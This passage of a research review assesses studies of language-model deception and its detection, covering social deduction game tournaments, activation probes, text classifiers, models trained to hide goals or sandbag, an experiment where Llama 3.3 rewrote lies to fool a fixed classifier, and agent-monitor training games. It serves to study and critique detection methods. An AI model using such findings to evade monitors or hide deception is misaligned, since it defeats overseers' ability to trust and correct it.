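When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had negative scores, from −0.005 to −0.167. Crewmates were more suspicious of the real impostors after meetings than before, yet impostors still won about a quarter of the games. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving. That is probably right about most wins, but a negative score does not rule out that an impostor's lies had an effect. Crewmates share real evidence in meetings, so suspicion might have risen further if the impostor had said nothing.

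Ratings based on wins barely tracked deceptive skill. In games between different models, a model's crewmate rating had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy at identifying impostors, but its impostor rating had a correlation of 0.22 with its deceptive efficacy, with an interval that includes zero. Two more elaborate rating systems did no better, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.17, because deceptive skill had little influence on who won.

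A single rating per model would be even worse. In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other in both roles, the crewmates won whichever model played them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) similarly found that deception rarely improved win rates across 1,100 games of Among Us. The impostors in those games mostly relied on vagueness rather than outright lies.

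### Whether deception or detection improves faster

If stronger models gain more as deceivers than as detectors, a company that monitors its best model with an equally capable one will gradually get worse at catching its deception. Two of the tournaments give conflicting evidence on whether stronger models do gain more as deceivers.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso give each model an Elo rating for deception, based on its games as an impostor, and another for detection, based on its games as a crewmate. Newer models had higher deception ratings, but detection ratings showed no such trend. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did best as impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso kept this conclusion when they presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025.

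*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in Mafia, where detection improved faster than deception as models' general ability rose. One mafioso faced five villagers, and the researchers compared each model's ratings in the two roles with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but villager ratings rose more steeply.

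Team composition may explain much of this disagreement. Engels and colleagues had one model play the mafioso and one model play all the villagers, so a better model improved its whole side. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso assigned their 18 models to the seven seats at random, so each model was one of two impostors or one of five crewmates. If a team's chances depend on the average skill of its members, a model's improvement raises that average by half as much when it plays impostor and by a fifth as much when it plays crewmate. Deception ratings would then rise two and a half times as fast as detection ratings even if both skills improved equally.

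The Mafia design may have its own bias, because five sharper villagers can pool what they notice while the mafioso works alone. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement and caution that others might scale differently. They found the opposite pattern in a game about hidden flaws in code, where attackers improved faster. However, stronger attackers gained mostly by producing more flaws that worked rather than flaws that were harder to notice.

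AmongUs-X also puts a single model on each side, and its results agree with those from Mafia. Among open models playing themselves, average detection skill rose from 0.80 in the smallest group to 0.83 in the largest, while deceptive efficacy fell from −0.05 to −0.10. The larger impostors were facing larger crewmates, which explains some of the decline, but Mirakhor also found no improvement with size when different models played each other.

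However, the benchmark's software may hide some differences between deceivers. It gives each impostor a plausible alibi and three lies to choose from, and it rejects statements that amount to a confession. With the check on statements, 55% of impostors' remarks in meetings contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% without it. This help probably matters most to weaker models, which would otherwise give themselves away.

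These games give slightly more support to the view that detection improves faster than deception, but the evidence is limited, and the Among Us ratings do not establish the opposite. All the detectors were also ordinary models that had not adapted to the deceivers they faced.

### A formula for Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) uses a version of Mafia with four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At the start, the mafioso automatically kills one villager and the detective automatically learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the result depends on which of them the remaining villager believes.

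The researchers propose that the mafioso's chance of winning, p, follows the formula

logit(p) = v(m − d)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here m is the mafioso's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. They derive it from three assumptions: only the difference between m and d matters, equal skills give each side an even chance, and a villager with v = 0 votes at random. The product v(m − d) is the simplest expression that satisfies all three.

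The mafioso won 35% of all games, which corresponds to a gap m − d of about −0.6 when v is 1, the average for the villagers tested. At the same gap, a villager with v = 2 would reduce the mafioso's chance of winning to 23%. If v is 0, the chance is 50% regardless of the mafioso's skill. Claude Sonnet 4 was close to this level as a villager, identifying the mafioso 51% of the time, while Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model, identified the mafioso 86% of the time. An evaluator who used Claude Sonnet 4 as the only villager would conclude that all deceivers were about equally good.

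The ten models allow 1,000 combinations of mafioso, detective and villager. Costa and Vicente tested 140 of these with 100 games each. They then repeatedly fitted the formula to 112 combinations and used it to predict the other 28. The average squared error was 0.0073, which is 77% lower than the 0.0312 they would have got by predicting 50% every time.

That baseline is easy to beat because the mafioso won far fewer than half the games. Predicting 35% every time would have given an error of about 0.0099, and the formula's error is only about a quarter lower. About 0.002 of the remaining error comes from chance, which is unavoidable when each result comes from 100 games. The formula therefore partly predicts how particular models will do against each other, but much less well than readers might conclude from the headline figure.

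In every combination tested, at least two of the three roles went to the same model, so nobody has checked the formula on any of the 720 combinations of three different models. Its largest errors came where it predicted a high chance of the mafioso winning, so it is least reliable for the most successful deceivers. The scores are also relative to the panel, because the researchers set the average m of their ten models to zero. Entering one excellent deceiver would therefore lower the scores of all the others.

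The formula's important assumption for measuring deception is that m is one number. As long as v is positive, the formula ranks deceivers in the same order against every villager, so it can't represent A and B from the earlier table, where A is better against X and B is better against Y. Almost perfect predictions would have been evidence that such reversals are rare among ordinary models, but they wouldn't have shown how a mafioso would do against a villager trained on that mafioso's past games.

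### The opponent nobody entered

Researchers have trained players of social deduction games by reinforcement learning, but none of these tournaments or benchmarks trains an opponent against the model being rated. Game Arena's poker tournament comes closest, since each model can study up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent. That is little data to adapt from, because even in the bluffing game, with only one decision to learn about, a detector needed roughly forty calls to recognise a constant bluffer.

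Cost is one likely reason. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands. At that rate, a million hands of training against it would cost about $380,000.

An evaluator could do much of the work with existing records, though. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have published every hand from their tournament, including the private cards, about 180,000 hands per model. Each model acted first in half of them, so the data contain several hundred examples of how it opened with each of the 169 kinds of starting hand. That is enough to estimate its opening strategy closely, although situations later in a hand vary too much to recur often. An exploiter built from these records could then play a short paid match against the model. The exploiter's average winnings, adjusted for luck, would be a lower bound on the model's exploitability under the tournament's conditions.

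## Studies that score deception with a single detector

Many studies of deception use a single detector and no opposing player. The detector reads finished transcripts or a model's internal states, and the researchers count its errors as the deceiver's successes.

### One judge and two sets of Mafia games

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tested whether language models deceive better than people. They had copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play 35 games of Mafia, each with ten players, two of them mafia. They compared these with 28 human games from an existing collection. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript without being told the players' roles and named two suspects. It named at least one real mafia member in 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better.

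The judge read each game several times, first up to the end of day 1, then up to the end of day 2, and so on, so there are more transcripts than games.

| Judge named at least one mafia member | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Up to day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Up to day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Up to day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Up to day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
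| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Part of the gap is unrelated to deception, because the human games had slightly fewer players on average and a random guess was therefore more likely to identify a mafia member. The judge beat random guessing by 14.5 percentage points on the GPT-4o games and by 18.3 on the human games, so correcting for chance reduces the gap from 6.4 points to 3.8.

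The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Seven more correct answers on the GPT-4o transcripts would have closed even the original gap. If all 198 transcripts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The actual error is larger because the later transcripts of a game repeat the earlier ones. The researchers would have needed nearly 1,000 games of each kind to reliably detect a real gap of 6 points. The order reverses on day 4, although they describe their result as consistent across days. That reversal is weak evidence because it compares only nine games with eight, but the results for the other days are not much more reliable.

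The transcripts also differ greatly in length. A GPT-4o game ran to about 30,000 words, in messages of about 110 words each, while a human game had about 430 words, in messages of about six. Kao and colleagues concluded that the long transcripts had not overwhelmed the judge, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But accuracy could rise with each day even if the extra conversation made the judge's task harder, because the night killings narrow the list of suspects. By day 3 the mafia have killed two bystanders, and a judge that rules these victims out and guesses among the other eight players will name a mafia member 46% of the time instead of 38%. Length could bias the comparison in either direction, since a longer transcript contains more clues and more irrelevant talk.

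The judge had no training on either set of games and relied on general ideas about how mafia players behave. In one game it accused a bystander of subtly steering the conversation. Kao and colleagues see such mistakes as evidence that the mafia had blended in. But the bystanders were copies of the same model as the mafia and probably had the same conversational habits. If every player seems to be steering the conversation, this judge will often pick the wrong one even when the mafia lie badly, so its score also depends on how the bystanders talk.

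A fair comparison needs a detector fitted to each kind of deceiver. An experimenter could train one detector on labelled GPT-4o games and another on labelled human games, using the same method and number of games, and then test each on games it had not seen. The games in both sets would need to be similar in length and number of players. If the GPT-4o mafia were still harder to find than the human mafia, that would be good evidence that they deceive better against detectors trained with that method on that many games. The human mafia could instead be harder to find, because copies of one model may share a tell that a fitted detector would learn quickly, while people differ from one another. Twenty-eight human games are too few for this test, because the detector must be trained on some and tested on others.

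### The same answers, read by people and by a classifier

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) compared an unfitted detector with a fitted one on the same deceiver. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime. One copy was told to tell the truth, while the other had committed the crime in the story and was allowed to lie. Players could ask each copy up to four questions and then had to choose one to shut down. In 415 completed sessions, they chose the deceiver 235 times (56.6%), slightly more often than guessing would.

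The deceptive agent asked the player questions roughly three times as often as the honest agent did. Its answers were slightly shorter, and 30% of them contained a hedge such as "perhaps" or "probably", compared with 17% of the honest agent's. The researchers counted the words, hedges, question marks and ellipses in each agent's answers and gave the counts to a logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each feature. The regression identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of sessions, plus or minus 4.2 points.

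The researchers validated the classifier by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the sessions into five groups, fitted the weights on four of them (about 332 sessions), predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The classifier therefore never predicted a session that had helped to set its weights. But every group contains the same model, instructions and three crime stories, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would work on a fourth story. A stricter test would have left out all the sessions for one story at a time.

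Much of the tell may come from the instructions. In each story, the deceiver has instructions to divert the conversation when the player asks about the crime. Asking a question back is an obvious way to do that, and question marks were the classifier's strongest clue. With other instructions, GPT-4.1 might have a different tell or none.

Still, the comparison between the two detectors is unusually well controlled. The people and the classifier each had to shut down exactly one of the two agents, so neither could catch more deceivers by accusing more often. They also judged the same answers, so the deceiver's behavior was identical for both scores. GPT-4.1 fooled people in 43.4% of sessions and the classifier in 24.4%. Neither figure measures GPT-4.1's deceptive ability alone, because each also depends on the detector. A detector that considered what the agents said, as well as how they said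 it, might be fooled in fewer than 24.4% of sessions.

The 19-point difference doesn't measure how much worse people are at detecting lies, though, because the classifier learned from hundreds of sessions with known answers, while a player normally had no practice and found out who was lying only at the end. Players who accused an agent outright were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not, and asking about specific facts of the case didn't help either. Nobody tested players who knew to watch for questions and hedges. Simply choosing the agent that used fewer words identified the deceiver 60.8% of the time, although the researchers tried this rule after seeing that the deceivers' answers were shorter.

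### Detectors that read internal states

A detector that reads a model's activations has information that neither GPT-4-Turbo nor the festival visitors had. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes outperformed text monitors, trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, each with a different kind of conversation or topic. In most families, the model answers a question and then says, truthfully or falsely, whether its answer was accurate. Activations differ between models, so a probe fitted to one model doesn't work on another. The researchers therefore trained new probes for each model, using the same transcripts. This fits the probes to the model but not to the way it deceives in the tests.

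They tested the probes on several kinds of deception that were not in the training data:

- agents secretly carrying out a side task, in two collections of simulated computer work
- models that changed a multiple-choice answer after seeing a hint, although they had given a different answer ten times out of ten without it
- Chinese models answering politically sensitive questions
- eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it

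The last test can't be done from the text alone, because the same denial may be a lie from one model and true from another. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. On the other three, the AUCs were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63.

Seven of these eight models came from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). *Did you lie?* tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, and reported AUCs between 0.62 and 0.75. Four months later, the best of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe designs had a median AUC of 0.908. The two teams filtered the models' answers differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the improvement probably came from the detectors. Anyone who had taken the first result as a measure of how well these models hide their goals would have overestimated that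 ability. A very simple method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying when asked, did just as well as the new probes, with a median AUC of 0.913.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the score that 99% of the honest steps in the test fell below, so every detector had a false-positive rate of exactly 1% and the comparison between them was fair. However, a company has to set the threshold before it sees the data, so its false-positive rate may be higher or lower than it intended. The 1% is also a rate per step, so if errors were independent, an honest agent would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-step task. In the test with the longest tasks, the researchers had to ask the model a more specific question about hidden side tasks to limit false alarms. They warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

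None of the models in these tests was trying to avoid the probes.

### Telling a model to conceal its lie

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested a deceiver that did try. The detector is a single number called residual rank, which measures how much of a model's internal activity lies outside its eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

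A singular value is the strength of the activity in one direction. Nyoma proposes that a model lying about something it knows has to handle both the truth and the lie, which spreads its activity over more directions.

In the main test, Nyoma told a small open model that it knew the answer to a question and would win a game by making the user believe something false, which it had to invent. For comparison, Nyoma asked the model to help a teammate with the same question. Nyoma kept only the questions on which the model knew the answer and chose to lie, which left 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question, and the AUC was 1.0. When Nyoma added an instruction to make the lie sound so natural that the user would never suspect it, the AUC stayed at 1.0 and the residual rank of the lies went up.

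Nyoma points out that the rise may be an artefact, because the prompt that asked for concealment was longer and residual rank tends to increase with length. In a separate test on 20 facts with a smaller model, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, and the separation was still perfect, so length probably doesn't explain the main result. But the samples are small. Even with no errors in 24 pairs, the true error rate could be as high as 12%, and with none in 11 pairs it could be as high as 24%.

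A bigger concern is that the detector may be responding to the instruction to deceive rather than to the lie, because all the lies came from prompts about winning by deception and all the truthful answers came from prompts about helping. A better test would use the same bluffing prompt for every question and compare the answers in which the model lied with any in which it told the truth anyway.

Even if the detector does respond to lying, the concealment test is a poor guide to the worst case. The adaptation budget of Nyoma's deceiver was a one-sentence instruction to sound natural to a user reading its words. The model had no information about residual rank, received no feedback on whether the detector had caught it, and could not change its weights. Training a model to conceal its lies would give it thousands of attempts, feedback on each, and new weights shaped by the attempts that worked.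 The KataGo experiments showed that success against an adversary that has stopped learning is weak evidence of success against one that keeps training.

Because the deceiver never succeeded, the test shows only that the detector's weakness is at least zero, which is true of every detector. Nyoma names training against the detector as the important open question.

Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to lie can make detectors less accurate, even when the model isn't trained against them. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, for which guessing scores 0.5. One probe scored 0.81 on models that lied because a prompt told them to, but only 0.65 on models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. The other probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and the classifier based on unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to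 0.50.

These drops do not all have the same cause. For two of the hidden behaviours, the researchers also tested models that were prompted to show the behaviour instead of trained to. The two detectors with the largest drops were close to guessing on these models too, so the type of lie was enough to defeat them without the training. The remaining probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that training did cause its decline, though one probe on two behaviours is thin evidence. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that when training does involve the detector, the model may become more honest or may learn to evade detection.

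### Whether the lies are lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did worst, with an AUC of 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at English-language mathematics questions and to deny it. The researchers suspect that the model didn't believe it had this habit when they asked, in which case its denial was not a lie. When they put an example of the habit into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. A low score alone doesn't show whether the detector missed lies or there were no lies to find.

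Smith and colleagues argue that this problem affects most tests of deception detectors, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labeling is difficult partly because strategy is hard to tell from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a habit, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A detector that finds such habits might not find strategic deception, or vice versa.

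Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In a prompt from MASK, a widely used benchmark, the model plays an agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often said an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor who speaks a false line on stage without lying to the audience.

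Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini had accepted the claim. If they are right, a researcher who labelled its claims to be Qwen as lies, because it calls itself Gemini elsewhere, would be mislabelling sincere answers.

Labels can be wrong even when the facts are clear. In another MASK example, the model plays a church's assistant that knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model said they were but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was handling them. MASK labels the answer honest because it checks only whether the model admits that the staff know. A language model that graded the whole transcript labeled it deceptive, and Smith and colleagues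 often agreed with this grader rather than with MASK.

Having speakers label their own statements doesn't solve the problem either. In the Werewolf study by Agarwal and colleagues, villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), nearly the same rate as werewolves, who labelled 56 of 74 (76%). The other players' judgements matched these labels 52% of the time, but a detector that called every statement deceptive would have matched about 70%. The 52% is therefore weak evidence about whether models can spot lies.

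Researchers have tried to get better labels by narrowing what they try to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that a model believes are false, and all their training examples contradict either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. This makes the labels much more reliable but leaves out true statements that mislead. Smith and colleagues add that it still leaves open what the model believes.

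Cooney and colleagues tried to verify the belief directly. They trained one model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, the model used the feminine form and mentioned the user's gender in its written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this method is circular. To prove that a model holds a hidden belief, they have to catch it revealing the belief somewhere, so their tests can include only lies that some method can already expose. This would exclude the lies that matter most in the worst case. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

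### Giving one player a lie detector

Smith and colleagues propose giving one player in a game a lie detector. This requires no labels, but it works only if lying well helps players win. Among Us would be a poor choice because Mirakhor found that impostors' wins depended little on deception.

The proposal also needs a fair comparison between detectors. Smith and colleagues found that current models may struggle to lie without a private scratchpad to plan in. But a player who could read the other side's scratchpad would probably spot the lies without any special tool. A detector that reads internal states is therefore worth using only if it is more useful than reading the scratchpad.

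The number of games needed depends on how much the detector helps. About 200 games are enough to show reliably that it raises a player's win rate from 50% to 60%, but showing a rise to 55% takes nearly 800.

A higher win rate could mean that the detector catches lies, or that the other player knows about it and stops lying. Both help the detector's owner, but only the first shows that the detector can recognise a lie. The experimenter could separate the two effects by running some games in which the other player doesn't know about the detector.

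The same design could measure deceptive capability. The evaluator would give a deceiver's opponents a detector fitted to that deceiver's past games and record how far the deceiver's win rate fell. The detector could learn from the players' roles, so nobody would have to label individual statements. The result would still depend on how well the opponents use the detector's advice, because a player that ignores a correct warning would make the deceiver look harder to catch than it is.

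### What fixed detectors do well

Adapting a detector to each deceiver takes data from that deceiver's past games, which a new model doesn't have. A fixed detector can score a new model on the first day. It can also need very little computation. The *RogueAI* classifier, once fitted, only counts words and punctuation, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes take far less computation to run than the language models they outperformed. This makes it easier to collect thousands of verdicts, which makes an evaluator less likely to mistake chance for a difference in skill.

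Fixed detectors are also repeatable, but to varying degrees. A probe or a logistic regression always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model may not. *MafiaScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting how models reason in social deduction games, put the same private questions to a model five times at each of nine saved points in its games. Of the 90 pairs of answers, 42 disagreed. Kao and colleagues set their judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero for this reason. That should help, but a company can still alter or withdraw a hosted model. An evaluator who needs the same judge next year would do better with an open model whose weights cannot change.

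The strongest argument for a fixed procedure is that it allows comparisons across many models. Cooney and colleagues gave the same prompted-lying test to 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, and trained each probe in the same way. All four of their methods detected lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. If each model had faced a different detector with a different budget, no one could tell whether the trend came from the models or from the detectors. The researchers tested only lies that a prompt asked for, and they don't know whether the trend holds for models trained to lie.

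Comparisons between models using a single detector are valid only while developers do not adapt their models to it, deliberately or by accident. Once the detector or its training data is public, a falling detection rate may mean that newer models are better at deception in general, or only that they are better at deceiving this detector. To find out which, an evaluator can fit a new detector to the newest model and check whether the detection rate returns to its earlier level.

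An adaptive evaluation also needs a fixed detector's score. If a fitted detector catches a model 90% of the time, that figure alone doesn't show whether the fitting found a specific weakness or any competent detector would have caught the model. Comparing it with the fixed detector's score on the same transcripts, at the same false-positive rate, shows how much the fitting added.

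## Experiments in which the detector or the deceiver learns

Smith and colleagues suggest that developers could use adversarial games to improve lie detectors as well as test them. Some researchers have begun to train detectors this way, and others have trained the deceiver against a fixed detector, but few have let both learn.

### A detector trained on scripted Avalon games

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, built a collection of 250 five-player games of Avalon, each with two traitors and no special roles. One loyal player, the investigator, has to name both traitors. The games are scripted, so the traitors never respond to the detector. A program fixed the roles, votes and mission results, and language models, mostly GPT-5.2, then wrote what the other players said, following an assigned tactic and skill level.

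The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate reasoning written by a larger model and then used reinforcement learning, where one of the rewards was for naming the right players. They trained several versions and tested them on the other 25 games and on 20 games that people had played.

| Both traitors named and nobody else | 25 new scripted games | 20 human games |
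|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 16.7% | 10% |
| Untrained, prompt A | 24% | 40% |
| Untrained, prompt B | 48% | 20% |
| Trained version that did best on scripted games (prompt B) | 72% | 35% |
| Trained version that did best on human games (prompt A) | 36% | 46.7% |
| Range over all eight trained versions | 33.3–72% | 20–46.7% |

Unlike prompt A, prompt B asks the model to label each speaker's tactic. The rise from 48% to 72% is a rise from 12 games to 18 after a single training run, so chance could explain it. Another version, using prompt A, is better evidence that training helped on scripted games. It solved 60% to 68% of them in three separate runs, compared with 24% without training.

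On the human games, training made little difference to the final verdict. The best trained version solved about nine of the 20, and the untrained model solved eight with the same prompt. Rewriting the prompt had a much larger effect. With a less detailed description of the game, the untrained model solved only one.

Saad and colleagues also scored the verdicts after every round using F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of traitors accused. On human games, every trained version scored between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 for the untrained model. But a detector that accused all five other players in every round would score 0.57. The trained versions were more selective than that, but much of their gain came from accusing more people. The version that did best on scripted games named 64% of the traitors in human games, up from 38% before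 training, while its false-positive rate rose from about 26% to 38%.

The trained detector is not close to a best response even to the scripted traitors. GPT-5.4, which wrote the reasoning used in training, named the right pair in 23 of the 25 test games without being told the roles, although a judge that knew the roles chose between two attempts in each round. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 with no training on the scripts, as many as the best trained version. Training seems to have brought a small model up to the level of a good general-purpose detector rather than helping it find a weakness that such a detector would miss.

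The detector is better described as narrowly fitted, but the human games don't show what it was fitted to, because they differed from the scripted games in several ways. They had six players, special roles such as Merlin, and human speech. The training also had a defect that could hurt performance on any test. During training, the model's input included the correct verdicts from earlier rounds, but during testing it included only the model's own verdicts. Copying the previous correct verdict would have solved 18 of the 25 scripted games.

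### Crewmates and the impostors trained to beat them

The deceivers do respond in an experiment by Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to play a simplified Among Us, with four crewmates and one impostor. Rewards for winning taught the crewmates little about discussion, since a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. So the researchers also trained them to predict the impostor after each message, and rewarded a speaker for moving the others towards the truth:

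reward = B(after the message) − B(before it)

B is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor. If three crewmates move from 30%, 40% and 20% to 50%, 50% and 35%, B rises from 0.90 to 1.35 and the speaker earns 0.45. The researchers reversed the sign for impostors, which gives almost the same quantity as Mirakhor's deceptive efficacy.

Against an impostor that didn't learn, the fully trained crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Untrained models won less than 20% of the time. Sarkar and colleagues then alternated between training impostors against the crewmates and training crewmates against the new impostors. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run.

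This experiment comes closer to measuring exploitability than any other here. The crewmates' win rate against a trained impostor is an upper limit on their worst-case win rate. The researchers also trained new crewmates against each impostor to see how much better a tailored opponent would do. When the two win rates are close, neither side has found much to gain by changing.

However, the players on both sides were trained from the same small model with the same learning method, so an impostor built on a stronger model would be a harder test. The win rates would also converge if both sides had stopped finding improvements that were still possible, as KataGo's adversaries did in several rounds. The win rates of 51% to 56% also aren't detection rates, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks.

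The first round of training shows how misleading a fixed deceiver can be. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on staying silent during discussions and voting out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. This won nearly every game, but an impostor that knew about it would have kept quiet too. The strategy works like the password in Carminati and colleagues' analysis of team games. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate from learning, so part of the detecting team stayed fixed throughout.

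The crewmates also learned to invent evidence against the right suspect. Their reward depended on whether the others ended up believing the truth, and false evidence could also convince them of it.

### Bidders that revise their strategy once

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let only the deceivers adapt. Two language models compete for a contract, and each has a private profile that lists its real abilities, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner from what the bidders say, which makes it the detector. A second copy of GPT-4o reads the profiles and counts the deceptive claims. After a bidding session, the model under test reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions, but its weights don't change.

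The researchers tested six models on 50 contracts. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after the revision. The low starting rate presumably reflects weak offers. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 88% to 94%, and the share of turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%. The bidders were already deceiving the client in most sessions, and the revision mainly made them more successful.

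It is hard to say how much of that success came from better deception rather than better salesmanship, because the experiment had no bidder that was both improved and honest. In another condition, the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. However, Gemini and Kimi-K2, another model steered towards honesty, made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session by the auditor's count, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided revision. Gemini's wins therefore don't show that better salesmanship was enough.

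Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that persists when competitors try alternatives. A single revision cannot show that, particularly against a client that never learns. They also argue that deceptive strategies carry over better to new situations. After revising their strategies towards deception on one contract, Gemini and Qwen3-Max won all nine contracts they had not seen. Qwen won about six of the nine after revising towards honesty. But the client in the new contracts was still GPT-4o, so the strategies may suit that model's judgement and not deceive other clients. Replacing the client, or letting it learn which winning bids had turned out to be false, would test this.

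### Rewriting statements for one classifier

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave people and a language model the same chance to adapt to a fixed detector. The detector was a classifier trained on personal stories labelled truthful or deceptive, with an AUC of 0.86. Each participant rewrote one story to try to reverse the classifier's verdict while keeping the story's meaning and approximate length. Llama 3.3, an open model, did the same for a set of stories. Both had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each. The researchers then removed rewrites that broke the rules or strayed too far from the original, which left 223 people and 278 stories rewritten by Llama for analysis.

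| Verdict reversed | Lies made to look truthful | Truths made to look deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The AUC after rewriting was 0.59 for the human versions and 0.77 for Llama's. By that measure the classifier did better on Llama's versions, even though it caught only 9% of the lies Llama had rewritten. Llama's rewriting made both lies and truthful stories look truthful. The lies still tended to rank as more suspicious than the truthful stories, but nearly all of both fell on the truthful side of the threshold. A detector given some of Llama's rewrites could probably have recovered part of its accuracy just by moving its threshold. Human rewriting made some stories look more truthful and others more deceptive, which damaged the ranking itself.

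The fall in AUC was also larger than it appears. The classifier's AUC was 0.86 on its whole test set, but the researchers used only stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Every truth among those stories ranked above every lie, so the AUC before rewriting was 1.

In a control experiment, Llama's success grew with its adaptation budget. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the lies, without mentioning deception, 35.4% passed as truthful. When they told it to make the lies look truthful, 53.8% passed on the first try, and up to ten tries with feedback raised this to 90.6%. Part of the last increase may come from the extra tries rather than from learning, since nobody tested ten tries without feedback. The 35.4% rate is a problem for any fixed detector of written lies, because a deceiver could reach it without knowing that the detector exists. *RogueAI*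 likewise never tested its word-counting classifier against a deceiver that had adapted to it.

Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier, so they can't say whether the rewritten lies would fool another one. They suggest repeating the experiment with several classifiers and with human judges.

The same concern applies to tests of what a model can do. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that a detector of deliberate underperformance failed once they revised the tested model, though it had worked on a fixed case.

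### An agent and a monitor that learn together

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a deceiver and its detector in the same game. Their starting point is that whoever rewards an AI agent usually sees only part of what it did, such as its final answer, so the agent can earn more by hiding how it got there. The game has three participants:

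- The *agent* does a task and receives a reward R, based on the part of its work that the evaluator sees.
- The *monitor* reads the full record and either describes a specific deception or reports that it found none.
- The *verifier*, a language model that never learns, checks the monitor's report and gives it a score V.

In the ideal scoring rule, a correct accusation earns the monitor +c, a correct report of no deception earns 0, and anything else costs it c. A monitor that accuses everyone would therefore lose points on every honest agent. The agent's payoff is R − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty, and the objective is

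max over agents of [ min over monitors of the average of (R − λV) ]

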